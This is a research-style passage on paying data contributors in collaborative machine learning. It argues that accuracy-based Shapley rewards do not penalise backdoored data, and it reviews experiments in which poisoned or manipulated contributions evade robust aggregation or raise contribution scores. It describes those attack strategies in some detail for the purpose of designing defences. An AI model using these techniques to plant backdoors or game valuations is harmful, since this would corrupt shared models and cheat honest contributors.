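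Brehmer and Gneiting (2018) show in *Properization* that the share of misclassified cases is proper but not strictly proper, rejecting a claim they had seen on blogs that accuracy isn't proper at all. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) explains that it isn't strictly proper because, with two classes, the score depends only on which side of one half the forecast falls on.

Authors use these terms differently. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) calls a rule "weakly proper" where most authors would say "proper", and uses "proper" to mean strictly proper. Under that usage, accuracy would not be proper.

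### Why a backdoor can't raise the expected reward under the paper's assumptions

Sim and colleagues show that accuracy isn't strictly proper, but they don't prove that it is truthful in the weaker sense. A short argument that isn't in their paper can be used to prove this under the same assumptions they use for their own reward rule. They assume that all sources agree on a Bayesian model, which starts with probabilities for the possible parameter values and updates them as data come in. They also assume that each source believes the validation set follows this model and the other sources submit honest data.

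Consider one validation image $x$ and one coalition that includes source $i$. Let $p(k \mid x)$ be the probability of class $k$ given the honest data of the whole coalition. The source submits some other dataset, and the resulting model picks the label $a(x)$. The image counts as correct if its true class is $a(x)$, so its expected score is the honest probability of that label:

$$p(a(x) \mid x) \le \max_k \, p(k \mid x)$$

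The right-hand side is the expected score of the honest model, which picks the class with the highest honest probability, so no other label can do better. This holds for every image and whatever data the other sources hold, so it also holds on average over both. A semivalue adds up these accuracies with weights that are never negative, and source $i$ can't affect the accuracy of coalitions it isn't in. Its expected semivalue is therefore highest when it submits its true dataset.

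The two sides are equal whenever $a(x)$ is also the honest top label. A backdoor has the same expected reward as honest data if, in every coalition that counts, it doesn't change the top label on any input that might be in the validation set.

This is a case of a general result that Brehmer and Gneiting describe. In any decision problem, if the forecaster's probabilities determine the best decision and the forecast is scored by how well that decision turns out, the score is proper. For accuracy, the decision is which label to pick. The score isn't strictly proper because many different forecasts lead to the same decision.

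The argument above requires the mediator to break ties by a fixed order. *Minimal Superior Penalties* (2026) describes three conventions for a forecast in which several classes share the highest probability: credit all of them, credit one chosen by a fixed order, or credit none. If the mediator credited every tied class, a model that gave all ten cell types a probability of 0.1 would count as right on every image. If the mediator credited none, the owner of an honest model would earn nothing for an image with an exact tie, and would gain by nudging the model towards either class. Exact ties are rare in practice, but sources could exploit a rule that credited all tied classes.

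By the same argument, when a clumsier backdoor changes the label on a clean image, the expected loss is the gap between the honest model's probabilities for the two labels. If the honest model gives one type 0.50 and another 0.40, switching from the first to the second loses a tenth of a correct label on average. Doing this on 1% of clean images in all of C's coalitions would lower C's expected reward by 0.1 percentage points, or £1,000 at £10,000 per point. Switching from a label with a probability of 0.95 to one with 0.01 would cost C nearly ten times as much. The loss of reward is therefore small if the backdoor changes labels on images that were hard to classify anyway.

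Such a switch can also turn out well by luck on a particular validation set. In *BadNets*, for instance, clean accuracy rose slightly with the flower trigger, but an attacker can't count on that.

### When the source has something else to gain

If C cared only about the payment, it would submit honest data, because backdoored data earns the same, poisoned images take effort to make, and C might be caught. The weakness matters when C has an interest outside the payment scheme. Suppose the backdoor is worth $b$ pounds to C after its costs, for instance because C also sells a diagnostic tool that competes with the shared model. Both datasets earn the same expected reward, so C does better by $b$ with the backdoored one and will choose it whenever $b$ is positive.

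A strictly truthful rule would lower the source's expected pay for adding a backdoor, but the loss might be too small to deter it. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) studies experts who care what happens as a result of their forecasts. In its example, a mayor asks the weather forecaster for the chance of rain and will move an outdoor ceremony to a banquet hall if it is high enough. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and might get a small kickback. Suppose the mayor moves the ceremony at anything above 50%, the forecaster believes the chance is 40%, and the fee is £100 minus £100 times the Brier score. Reporting 51% lowers the expected fee by $100 \times 0.11^2$, or £1.21, so a £2 kickback makes the lie worthwhile even though the Brier score is strictly proper.

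Boutilier's remedy is to pay the expert a fee that depends on the forecast and offsets the expert's own stake, so that the fee and the stake together act as a proper score. This requires the mayor to know the stake. With only a rough idea of it, the mayor can't guarantee honesty in general, but can limit how far the expert departs from it. A mediator would have a harder time, because the mayor knows which decision the expert wants to influence, whereas C's benefit might come long after deployment, from a trigger that nobody else knows about.

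Companies in the same market can benefit simply from their rivals doing worse. In *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization*, Dorner, Pashaliev and colleagues (2023) model firms that train together and want a good model for themselves and bad models for everyone else. In the simplest version, each firm estimates an average from its own samples and sends the estimate to a server, which averages all the estimates. A firm's payoff is the average squared error of the other firms minus $\lambda_i$ times its own squared error, where $\lambda_i$ is a constant. A firm can add noise to what it sends and then subtract that noise from the average it gets back, so the noise hurts only the others. They prove that firms often have an incentive to distort their estimates so heavily that working together becomes useless.

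Side payments can restore honesty by penalising firms that manipulate their updates. The expected payments cancel out when everyone is honest, so firms still have reason to join. If firms were paid by accuracy, adding noise to their updates would also reduce their pay, because it worsens the shared model on ordinary inputs. A backdoor lets a competitor harm its rivals without that loss, and the competitor knows on which inputs to distrust the model.

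### When the source knows something about the validation set

The result that a backdoor can't raise the expected reward depends on C not knowing the exact validation images and their labels. If C knew them, it would have no uncertainty about the validation set to average over. It could then choose its data to fit those labels, including ones that its honest data made seem unlikely.

Less knowledge than that can be enough, as Chen, Qi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Proper Dataset Valuation by Pointwise Mutual Information*. They took two-class image sets in which a feature unrelated to the class, such as the background colour behind a handwritten digit, was distributed differently in the training and test images. They removed training images until the mix of colours within each class matched the test set. Nothing was wrong with the discarded images, so removing them could only make the data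 less informative. They confirmed this with a score that estimates how much information the training data contain about the test data.

| Images | Feature matched to the test set | Change in test accuracy (points) | Change in informativeness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 0 and 1 | Background colour | +0.54 | −13.96 |
| Aeroplanes and cars | Type of image corruption | +0.82 | −4.68 |
| Cats and dogs | Artistic style | +1.00 | −2.75 |

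Discarding mislabelled digit images raised accuracy by 0.31 points, and discarding the same number of good images raised it more. The datasets were small, with 80 to 480 images, and the gains might shrink with more data. But gains of this size could make up for the half-point loss that a backdoor might cause. A source that knows something about the validation set could then submit a backdoor and still earn as much as an honest source, or slightly more. Any extra money would come from matching the validation set, because the backdoor itself doesn't raise accuracy.

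### When contributors supply the validation data

A backdoor earns money directly if the validation set contains its trigger. This could happen if the mediator lacks enough labelled images and asks the hospitals for some, perhaps because privacy rules make it hard to collect its own.

Suppose 5% of the validation examples come from A and carry A's trigger, along with the labels that A's backdoor produces. Any model trained with A's data matches those labels, and no other model does. Accuracy on the other 95% is unchanged. The accuracy of coalition $S$ becomes

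$$v'(S) = 0.95\, v(S) + 0.05 \cdot \mathbf{1}[A \in S]$$

For A alone, that is $0.95 \times 0.70 + 0.05 = 0.715$. For B and C together, it is $0.95 \times 0.72 = 0.684$. The full set of new figures is:

| Coalition | Clean validation set | With A's triggered examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.095 |
| A | 0.70 | 0.715 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.570 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.570 |
| A and B | 0.80 | 0.810 |
| A and C | 0.80 | 0.810 |
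| B and C | 0.72 | 0.684 |
| A, B and C | 0.86 | 0.867 |

A's Shapley value is now

$$\phi'_A = \tfrac{1}{3}(0.620) + \tfrac{1}{6}(0.240) + \tfrac{1}{6}(0.240) + \tfrac{1}{3}(0.183) \approx 0.348$$

A's value was previously 0.313, and B's and C's each fall from 0.223 to 0.212. A earns about £34,000 more, and B and C lose about £11,000 each. In total, the mediator pays £12,000 more for a model that seems to have improved from 0.860 to 0.867, but the model's accuracy on clean images is unchanged and it now has a backdoor.

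These figures follow from a formula that holds for any semivalue. The triggered examples add 0.05 to A's contribution to each coalition, and the weights add up to 1, so $\phi'_A = 0.95\,\phi_A + 0.05$. The others keep 95% of what they had. A's gain is therefore $0.05 \times (1 - \phi_A)$, which is larger for a source whose honest data are worth less. C would have gained about £39,000 from the same backdoor. The backdoor doesn't have to be reliable. If it worked on a share $r$ of the triggered examples, A's gain would be $0.05 \times (r - \phi_A)$, so A would profit from any success rate above 31%.

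Sim and colleagues found a similar problem in a version of their scheme for a mediator with no validation set. The mediator randomly splits each source's data into a training part and a held-out part, then scores every coalition on each held-out part. A source's reward is the sum of its semivalues across all the held-out parts, including its own. In their example, a source has two measurements of an unknown average, one in each part. If the true measurements are 4 and 6, the source can submit 5 and 5 instead, so that its training data predict its held-out data perfectly.

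Another test used three sources and data from a known formula. One source copied a tenth of its data, moved two of the six input features in the copies to just below the lowest values it had observed, gave all the copies the same made-up output, and added them to its submission. Only models trained with its data could predict these points well, and its reward rose above what it would have earned honestly. The same strategy backfires when the mediator has its own validation set. In a test with 20 sources, it lowered the cheating source's average Shapley value from 0.016 to −0.006.

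The injected points in this experiment work much as A's triggered examples do. They teach the model a rule for a region that nobody else's data cover, and the source then earns a reward for knowing the rule. However, the experiment didn't involve a backdoor, and its rewards depended on predicted probabilities instead of accuracy.

The fix is to exclude a source's own held-out data when calculating its reward. With this change, honest data usually earned the most in the paper's experiments. An exception occurred when the mediator held out half of each source's data instead of a quarter. Submitting duplicates then raised the reward on the data generated from the formula, perhaps because the duplicates made up for the half that the mediator hadn't trained on. The paper therefore recommends holding out only a small part of each source's data.

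In the hospital example, the fix means that A's triggered examples no longer count towards A's own reward but still count for B and C:

| | Clean validation set | A's triggered examples count for everyone | They count only for B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £313,000 | £348,000 | £313,000 |
| B | £223,000 | £212,000 | £212,000 |
| C | £223,000 | £212,000 | £212,000 |
| Total | £760,000 | £772,000 | £738,000 |

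(The totals are rounded separately.) A no longer gains from the attack, but B and C still lose. Sim and colleagues also found in their experiments that the injected data lowered the other two sources' rewards even with the fix in place. If A competes with B and C, their loss may be reason enough for A to attack.

The fix also weakens fairness. Two sources that contribute equally to every coalition may earn different amounts because the mediator scores them on different held-out data. And the fix assumes that sources act alone. If A and C agreed on a trigger, each would be rewarded for the backdoor when scored on the other's held-out images.

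### When the model or the other sources are wrong

The agreed model may not describe the validation set. Suppose the experts who labelled the mediator's images used an outdated rule and mislabelled one cell type as another. A hospital that knew this could relabel its own images to match and expect higher accuracy. A source could also earn more from a backdoor if the trigger happened to resemble something in the validation set. For instance, if one brand of microscope printed a small square on its images, and nearly all the validation images from that microscope showed healthy cells, a rule linking squares to healthy cells would raise accuracy.

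Sim and colleagues tested errors in the model by adding noise to the validation outputs. Honest data earned the most when the noise was low. With more noise, a source could sometimes earn more by withholding half its data or adding noise of its own, since this made the model less confident and so less badly wrong. This explanation depends on a score that takes confidence into account, which accuracy doesn't, so the result may not apply to rewards based on accuracy.

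In one of their tests, honest data didn't earn the highest Shapley value, even without added noise. The test used real images of blood cells, divided among six sources. A source that submitted its data three times raised its average Shapley value from 1.160 to 1.167. They attribute this to the model's very uncertain starting assumptions, which the duplicates helped to overcome.

If other sources are dishonest, honesty may no longer be the best reply. In the stained-cell example, A has three diseased cells and one healthy one, and B submits three cells labelled "healthy". Suppose A knows that B made these up. On A's own evidence, a stained cell has a $2/3$ probability of being diseased, but the model trained on both datasets will predict "healthy" and be right only a third of the time. If A submits everything twice, the model predicts "diseased" and A's expected accuracy doubles. Sim and colleagues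 also found that honest data usually remained the best choice when another source was dishonest, but that duplication could earn a higher reward when that source's data were very noisy, with 10% of outputs wrong in one test and 6% in another.

Paying each source for the accuracy of its own data alone would protect honest sources from this, at the cost of fairness.

### Training that minimises a loss

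The hospitals would most likely train an ordinary neural network, which isn't Bayesian. Training searches for a single set of parameters that makes a loss small, and the resulting model may not predict the label that the honest evidence favours. Sim and colleagues left such models to future work because this extra step makes truthfulness harder to prove.

A small example shows that truthfulness can fail. A hospital has measured one healthy cell at −1 and two diseased cells at 1 and 20. The mediator codes healthy as −1 and diseased as 1, fits a straight line by least squares, and calls a cell diseased when the line is above zero. The cell at 20 makes the line flatter and moves the cutoff to about 0.83. Without it, the cutoff would be 0, halfway between the other two cells. If the real boundary is near 0, the hospital earns more by withholding the measurement at 20, even though it is correct.

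Poisoned data could in principle improve a model by a similar accident, and the proof for Bayesian models doesn't exclude it. For ordinary networks, we therefore need experiments to find out whether the source of manipulated data is paid the same, less or more, and some have measured clear gains for the attacker.

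## What experiments show about paying for manipulated contributions

To test the remark by Sim and colleagues directly, researchers would value one hospital's honest data, add a backdoor, and value the data again with everything else unchanged. They would report the hospital's reward both times, along with the attack success rate. Published experiments cover parts of this design. One group simulated a market in which some sellers' data contained backdoors, but did not measure what the same sellers would have earned with honest data. Other researchers raised a participant's measured contribution without planting a backdoor.

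### A simulated market with backdoored sellers

The closest evidence on backdoors and payment comes from a benchmark by Song and colleagues, which simulates a market for model updates. A buyer, such as a hospital that has a small labelled dataset, wants a better model. Ten sellers train the current model on their own data and send in updates. A broker decides which updates to accept, combines them and pays the sellers. Three of the sellers are malicious, and each poisons half of its data. Depending on the data, the trigger is a small patch in an image, a meaningless word at the end of a question, or a fixed value in five columns of a table.

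By default, this market pays a seller a fixed amount for each round in which the broker accepts its update, and nothing otherwise. Because payment depends on acceptance rather than validation accuracy, the payments are not evidence for or against the claim about rewards based on accuracy. They show how often the broker accepts a backdoored contribution as useful.

Song and colleagues used five datasets: photographs of objects, handwritten characters, short questions, hospital discharge records and shopping records. They compared twelve ways of combining the updates. The simplest, FedAvg, averages all of them. The other eleven are "robust" rules, which researchers designed to limit the influence of bad updates. Three of these come up repeatedly:

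- Multi-Krum measures the distance between every pair of updates and drops the ones farthest from the rest.
- FLTrust compares the direction of each update with that of an update computed on the buyer's own dataset, and gives more weight to updates that agree with it.
- MartFL sorts the updates into clusters and accepts sellers whose updates lie close to the main one.

Most work on robust training measures whether the model's accuracy stays high and the attack success rate stays low. Song and colleagues also measured who got paid, by recording the shares of malicious and honest sellers that the broker accepted. A rule can do well at protecting the model and badly at paying the right sellers, or the reverse. For instance, a broker who threw away half of all updates might stop a backdoor but leave many honest sellers unpaid.

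These are the results for CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes:

| Rule | Accuracy | Attack success rate | Honest sellers accepted | Malicious sellers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 46.3% | 79.8% | 100% | 100% |
| FLTrust | 48.4% | 79.8% | 98.6% | 96.1% |
| MartFL | 46.9% | 74.9% | 62.5% | 42.3% |
| Multi-Krum | 19.1% | 90.7% | 17.7% | 58.6% |

FLTrust preserved the model's accuracy but accepted nearly all the malicious sellers, and the backdoor worked as well as with plain averaging. MartFL was somewhat better at distinguishing malicious sellers from honest ones, but it rejected more than a third of the honest sellers and hardly weakened the backdoor. Under Multi-Krum, a malicious seller was over three times as likely to get paid as an honest one, the opposite of what its designers intended. Six of the other rules blend or mask the updates without rejecting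 any seller, so every seller gets paid.

Song and colleagues tried various settings of these rules on CIFAR-100. None kept accuracy at 40% or more while accepting at most 20% of the malicious sellers. They conclude that current filters cannot make such a market economically secure. But the results for Multi-Krum on the other datasets are more mixed than that:

| Data | Accuracy with FedAvg | Accuracy with Multi-Krum | Attack success rate with Multi-Krum | Honest sellers accepted | Malicious sellers accepted |
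|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters | 89.0% | 88.0% | 5.3% | 42.9% | 0% |
| Discharge records | 61.4% | 49.5% | 0.4% | 42.9% | 0% |
| Questions | 70.8% | 51.3% | 49.5% | 23.8% | 44.4% |
| Shopping records | 49.4% | 20.6% | 98.4% | 22.4% | 47.7% |

On handwritten characters, Multi-Krum kept out every malicious seller and almost eliminated the backdoor, but lowered accuracy by one point. This result is better for the buyer than for the honest sellers, because on average the broker paid only three of the seven honest sellers.

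All of these runs include malicious sellers, so they don't show how much the backdoors themselves reduce accuracy. The share of poisoned data was also large. If all sellers held equal amounts, 15% of the market's training data would be poisoned. A malicious seller that wanted to protect its payment would probably poison much less.

### Why honest but unusual sellers lose out

Each seller in the benchmark has a different mix of classes, as hospitals do in practice. Suppose hospital A is the only one with many images of a rare cell type. Its update moves the model in a direction that no other seller's does, so the update is valuable to the buyer but also looks like an outlier. Malicious sellers who share a trigger and a target class send updates that resemble each other. A filter that treats agreement as a sign of quality will favour the malicious sellers over A.

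In the discharge records experiment, honest sellers' updates had almost nothing in common, while the malicious ones formed a dense group. MartFL accepted 57.2% of the malicious sellers and 52.5% of the honest ones. Song and colleagues call this adverse selection, the economists' term for a market in which bad goods crowd out good ones.

Protecting patients' privacy makes the problem worse. Sellers can add random noise to their updates so that nobody can reconstruct individual records from them. When only the honest sellers in the benchmark did this, the share of them accepted at the strongest level of noise fell from 99.7% to 51.0% under FLTrust and from 64.2% to 37.1% under MartFL. The share of malicious sellers accepted by MartFL rose from about 42% to 67%, because the honest updates were more spread out and easier to hide among.

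Sellers who don't get paid may also leave. Song and colleagues ran the same market over five tasks in a row and assumed that honest sellers quit after a set number of consecutive unpaid rounds, while malicious sellers never quit. Under MartFL, when honest sellers quit after two unpaid rounds, only malicious sellers remained. When they quit after three, the market was 95% malicious. When they tolerated five, five of the seven honest sellers stayed. FLTrust lost almost no honest sellers because it accepts nearly everyone. These outcomes depend heavily on the assumed patience of the sellers, which nobody has measured in a real market.

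When the market grew from 10 sellers to 100, the share of malicious sellers that MartFL accepted fell from 43% to 12%, and the attack success rate fell from 71% to 33%. Song and colleagues stress that the number of malicious sellers paid in each round rose from about 1.3 to 3.6. But MartFL also accepted many more honest sellers, so the malicious sellers' share of all payments fell from about 22% to 6%. This looks like a real improvement for a buyer with a fixed budget.

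Halving or doubling the size of the buyer's own dataset barely changed who got paid, but when its mix of classes differed greatly from that of the task, the model did no better than chance in seven runs out of ten. A dishonest buyer could exploit FLTrust by distorting the reference update. The broker then accepted a favoured seller in every round and most honest sellers only 40% to 70% of the time. Diehl and Wilson's worry about a dishonest valuer applies here too.

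Payment by validation accuracy avoids part of this problem. If the validation set contains the rare cell type, hospital A's data raise the accuracy of each coalition it joins, so A earns a reward however different its images look. But a mediator worried about backdoors might filter out unusual contributions before valuing the rest. The rejected hospital would then earn nothing, even though its data might be the most useful.

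### Payment in proportion, and sellers who adapt

An all-or-nothing payment is a crude measure of a contribution, so Song and colleagues also paid sellers in proportion to the weight that FLTrust gave their updates. With no minimum weight, the model reached 48.5% accuracy and every malicious seller was paid. The three malicious sellers together got 24.6% of the money, or 8.2% each, while the honest sellers got 10.8% each. A seller that poisoned half of its data was therefore paid about a quarter less than an honest one.

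This compares different sellers rather than two submissions by the same seller, but it gives a rough idea of how little such a market might cut the payment for a heavy-handed backdoor. It also conflicts with another statement in the benchmark, that FLTrust gives malicious updates negligible weight, because the malicious sellers would then have earned almost nothing. Requiring a minimum weight didn't help, since even the lowest threshold tested, 0.1, excluded all the sellers, honest and malicious, and the model learned almost nothing.

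Sellers can also learn which updates the broker will pay for. In one test, malicious sellers working independently varied their updates, saw which ones earned a payment, and adjusted. FLTrust accepted these sellers from the start. MartFL resisted at first, but after 11 rounds in one run and 20 in the other, it accepted them almost 60% of the time.

Song and colleagues calculated when this becomes worthwhile. Let $c$ be the number of rounds lost to learning, $s$ the rate of acceptance afterwards and $p$ the payment per round. They define the net revenue after $T$ rounds as

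$$R(T) = (T - c)\,s\,p - c\,s\,p = (T - 2c)\,s\,p$$

With $c$ at about 15.5, the average of the two runs, the formula gives a break-even point of about 31 rounds for the seller. However, it counts the lost rounds twice, because the first term already leaves them out and the second subtracts them again. A seller with no other expenses makes a profit from its first payment.

To judge incentives, it is more useful to compare these adaptive attackers with honest sellers. In the main test on the same images, MartFL accepted honest sellers 62.5% of the time, slightly more often than it accepted the attackers. Adapting raised the attackers' pay to about what honest sellers earned, but not above it.

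Sellers who worked together did better. Song and colleagues tested a single operator running several sellers. To deliver a backdoor without losing pay, the operator estimated the centre of the honest updates and placed all of its own updates near it. MartFL accepted these sellers 80% of the time, and 98% of the time when they knew the exact centre. The malicious group was therefore paid more often than honest sellers usually were.

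Neither method transfers directly to the three hospitals. The operator needed several identities, which Sim and colleagues' assumptions rule out. Both methods also rely on shaping the model updates directly, which a hospital that hands over images cannot do.

### The value scores of backdoored sellers

To check the payments, Song and colleagues also estimated the sellers' Shapley values from a sample of coalitions. They scored each coalition on the buyer's own dataset, which the sellers had not touched. This part of the benchmark resembles the hospital scheme much more closely than the payments do, because it measures how much each contribution helps on clean held-out examples.

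With MartFL and CIFAR-100, the malicious sellers received 49% of the total value and the honest sellers 51%. On average, each malicious seller received 16% and each honest seller 7%. Under the leave-one-out and Banzhaf values, the two groups' shares were also comparable, although the leave-one-out figures differed more. A market that paid according to these shares would reward sellers of backdoored data generously. Song and colleagues conclude that the fault lies in the valuation and that a different payment rule wouldn't correct it.

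These percentages can mislead because they count only positive values. Suppose a seller's update is worth +2 in one round and −3 in the next. The seller's total contribution is −1, but the comparison counts it as +2. Song and colleagues say that the malicious sellers' contribution to the model was negative, which is hard to reconcile with a 49% share unless something like this happened. A hospital might have earned much less if its reward had also counted the rounds with negative values.

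Two other measures were useless for this comparison. Influence functions, which estimate how a small change in the weight of some data would affect the model, gave almost every seller a negative value. The core, a way of dividing money so that no group of sellers would do better by leaving, did not exist in any round.

On balance, these results agree with the argument about coverage. Scores on clean examples did not single out sellers whose data contained a working backdoor. The results do not show that the backdoor left those sellers' values unchanged, because the benchmark does not include a valuation of the same seller's data without the poison.

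A smaller study provides contrary evidence. In *FedSV*, Otmani, El-Azouzi and Labatut (2025) used Shapley values based on accuracy to find and exclude malicious participants in federated training. They divided images of handwritten digits among 20 participants, giving each participant images of only three of the ten digits. In every round, the server estimated each participant's Shapley value from accuracy on test images and combined it with the values from earlier rounds. If the values fell into two clearly separate groups, the server left the participants in the lower group out of the next model.

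This worked very well against participants who reversed the sign of every number in their local model. Even when half of the participants were malicious, the final accuracy was close to that of training with no attack. But reversing the signs ruins a model, so any score based on accuracy should detect it. Otmani and colleagues also tested backdoors and call the results "qualitatively similar", but give no figures.

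If the server did exclude backdoored participants for low accuracy, their backdoors must have made the model noticeably worse on ordinary digits. That is possible, since an attacker with images of only three classes has little clean data to offset the poisoned examples. Such exclusions would count against the idea that backdoors generally escape accuracy-based scores, though some still might. Without the clean accuracy and the attack success rate, we can't tell how well hidden these backdoors were. Otmani and colleagues also mention an earlier system, BatFL, which used Shapley values to look for backdoors in federated health-care models.

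### Raising a contribution score without a backdoor

Other researchers have asked whether a participant can raise its score, rather than keep its score while adding something harmful. In the most recent work, *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (Gao, Hui and colleagues, 2026), ten participants trained a model together, each with about 3,000 images and a different mix of classes. In each round, the server measured how much each participant's update improved the model when added to various groups of the others' updates. A participant's score was its total over all rounds, a version of the Shapley value for federated training.

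The attacker was the participant with the lowest score. In each round, it used a ready-made image generator to produce a small batch of synthetic images from classes that were rare or missing in its own data. It adjusted these images so that training on them would push the model in the direction the model was already moving, and by a similar amount. It then trained on its real and synthetic images together and submitted the result in the usual way.

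Gao and colleagues report each participant's share of the total score, after shifting the scores so that none is negative. Before the attack, the attacker ranked last of the ten participants in every case.

| Images | Network | Share without attack | Share with attack | New rank | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 5.5% | 16.8% | 2 | +0.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | WRN-28-10 | 0.0% | 7.6% | 6 | +7.1 |
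| CIFAR-10 | VGG16 | 0.0% | 11.6% | 4 | −1.9 |
| Clothing | ResNet-18 | 0.0% | 7.4% | 6 | −0.9 |
| Clothing | WRN-28-10 | 0.0% | 8.9% | 7 | −4.4 |
| Clothing | VGG16 | 0.0% | 10.7% | 5 | −3.6 |
| House numbers | ResNet-18 | 0.0% | 9.3% | 6 | −2.9 |
| House numbers | WRN-28-10 | 0.0% | 9.5% | 7 | +2.1 |
| House numbers | VGG16 | 0.0% | 12.6% | 6 | −2.4 |

The attacker's share rose in all nine cases. It averaged 10.5% with the attack, about what an equal split among ten participants would give. So the attack typically raised the least valued participant to about average. Participants who already ranked near the top gained little or nothing.

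Accuracy fell in six of the nine cases, by as much as 4.4 points, although Gao and colleagues describe it as stable. These losses are larger than many backdoors cause, but smaller than those from cruder attacks in the same tests. Flipping labels, for example, lowered ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 76.8% to 64.7% and barely changed the attacker's share.

This may not be cheating, because an image generator trained on similar pictures contains knowledge that the other participants may lack. Sim and colleagues accept synthetic data as honest when it reflects what the source knows. Where accuracy rose by seven points, the attacker may have deserved more credit. A simpler version of the attack is harder to justify, because its update adds little that the server doesn't already have. The participant used no synthetic images, but copied the direction of the overall update and scaled its own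 update to a normal size. In another set of runs, this moved it from tenth place to seventh with a share of 10.5%, compared with fourth place and 16.3% for the full attack.

The attacker needs the generator, access to the shared model in every round, control over its own training, and a general idea of how the server scores contributions. It also needs to know the direction of the overall update. Gao and colleagues say the attacker can infer this direction from successive versions of the shared model, but their detailed procedure takes it from the other participants' updates, which a real attacker wouldn't see.

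A common defence, which discards updates that lie far from the rest, almost never caught the attacker. At most 2% of its flags were correct, whereas picking one of the ten participants at random would be correct 10% of the time. The attack makes the attacker's update look typical, so the defence tends to flag other participants instead.

### Earlier attacks on contribution scores

Imitating the overall update is an older technique. In *ACE* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), a participant with poor data almost entirely stopped training on it. Instead, the participant kept the last few versions of the shared model, predicted the next change from them, and submitted the prediction as its own work. This took 0.004 seconds per round in one test, compared with 1.1 seconds for honest training.

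The experiments used three image datasets and five ways of measuring contributions. Two measures, a federated Shapley value and the leave-one-out value, compare models with and without a participant. A third scores each participant's own model by its validation accuracy. The last two compare the direction of a participant's update with that of the combined update, and are especially easy to exploit.

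The usual measure of agreement in direction is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two updates in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. Suppose two participants have updates $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. The combined update points halfway between them, so each has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with it. If the first participant doubles its update to $(2, 0)$, the combined update turns towards it. The first participant's similarity rises to 0.89 and the second's falls to 0.45, although the first has contributed nothing new.

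Xu and colleagues proved that enlarging an update in this way never lowers the attacker's similarity. They also proved that a large enough factor lets the attacker overtake any other participant when the server takes a weighted average. In a test with equal amounts of data, the attacker's share of the total score rose from 9.6% to 19.2% even without enlarging its updates. Making them two and a half times as large raised its share to 20.7%.

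On a collection of photographs in 200 classes, the attacker moved from last place to second when the server scored each participant's own model by its accuracy on validation images. But its share of the total reward was only 10.8%, slightly more than the 10% of an equal split. The participants' scores were close together, so a large jump in rank could mean a small change in money.

The shared model's accuracy was at most 1.4 percentage points lower than with honest training across all the settings, and in one it was almost four points higher. It could rise because the attacker's poor data no longer influenced the model. Five existing defences flagged the attacker in at most two of the 60 rounds.

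A participant may also cheat during the valuation. In federated training, the mediator doesn't have the data, so it may need the participants' help to find out how a coalition would have performed without some of its members. Most valuation methods assume that participants help honestly. In a data overvaluation attack, a participant exploits this assumption to make its data seem more valuable. A modified measure, Truth-Shapley, is meant to remove the incentive to do this under a Bayesian model of participants' beliefs.

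A mediator that holds all the images is much less exposed to these attacks. It trains the model for each coalition itself, so no hospital can submit a predicted update, enlarge one or interfere with the valuation. C could still include the synthetic images in its dataset, but it would have to prepare them in advance, without seeing the model or adjusting them during training. Nobody has measured how much of the gain would remain.

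### A backdoor and a higher score together

None of these experiments shows a participant planting a backdoor and also receiving a higher contribution score than the same participant would have received for honest work. Gao and colleagues and Xu and colleagues raised scores but planted no backdoors. Song and colleagues planted backdoors and reported both payments and value scores, but they did not measure what the same sellers would have received for honest contributions. Their coordinated sellers come closest, since the broker accepted them more often than it usually accepted honest sellers. The market paid for acceptance, and these sellers got the extra pay by imitating the consensus.

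Xu and colleagues tested one technique from backdoor research. A well-known attack on federated training enlarges the malicious update so that the backdoor survives averaging. They enlarged the update without including a backdoor and tested whether this raised the participant's score. It was consistently less effective than their own method, and in the test with 200 classes the participant stayed in last place. They explain that backdoor attacks aren't designed to raise a contribution.

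*Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (2026) cites other recent work in which poisoned data changed contribution scores, though poisoned data need not contain a backdoor. The paper proposes scoring participants on how they affect the model's reliability and resilience as well as its performance. This would at least make payment depend partly on resistance to attack.

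A hospital could try submitting a backdoor along with synthetic images of cell types that it lacks. As with a source that matches its data to the validation set, the images might raise accuracy by more than the backdoor lowers it, although the backdoor itself would earn nothing.

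## Scoring probabilities instead of top labels

Validation accuracy isn't strictly truthful because a source can change the model's probabilities without changing its top labels. Sim and colleagues therefore propose basing rewards on the probabilities. Each source still receives a semivalue, but it is computed from how much training on the data raises the model's probabilities for the correct validation labels.

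### The log-score valuation function

Write $D_S$ for the combined data of coalition $S$ and $T^*$ for the mediator's actual validation set. The new data valuation function is

$$v(S) = \log p(T^* \mid D_S) - \log p(T^*)$$

The value of a coalition $S$ is the log-probability that a model trained on $D_S$ gives to the validation set, minus the log-probability from a model that has seen no data. The empty coalition therefore has a value of zero.

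A classifier takes the images as given and predicts only their labels. In that case the mediator can also score each image separately and take the average, and Sim and colleagues show that this keeps the guarantees:

$$v(S) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left[\log p_S(y_j \mid x_j) - \log p_\emptyset(y_j \mid x_j)\right]$$

Apart from the constant, this is the negative of the cross-entropy loss that most classifiers minimise in training. With ten cell types, a model without data might give each type a probability of 0.1. If a trained model gives the correct type 0.90, that image contributes $\log 9 = 2.20$ to the sum. At 0.60 it contributes 1.79, and at 0.05 it contributes −0.69, so bad data can have a negative value.

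A source doesn't know the correct labels in advance, so its incentive depends on the expected score. Suppose the honest data imply that a cell is diseased with probability 0.9 and healthy with probability 0.1. The expected log score of the honest model is

$$0.9\log 0.9 + 0.1\log 0.1 = -0.325$$

If altered data lead to a model that gives 0.6 and 0.4 instead, the expected score is

$$0.9\log 0.6 + 0.1\log 0.4 = -0.551$$

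The source expects to lose 0.226 by altering the data, although the expected accuracy stays at 0.9 because both models label the cell diseased. The loss is large compared with how much the honest data improve the score. A model without data would give each answer a probability of one half and score −0.693. The honest data raise that score by 0.368, while the altered data raise it by only 0.142.

### The proof for a single dataset

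The 0.226 is an example of a Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. For probabilities $p$ and $q$ over the same outcomes, it is

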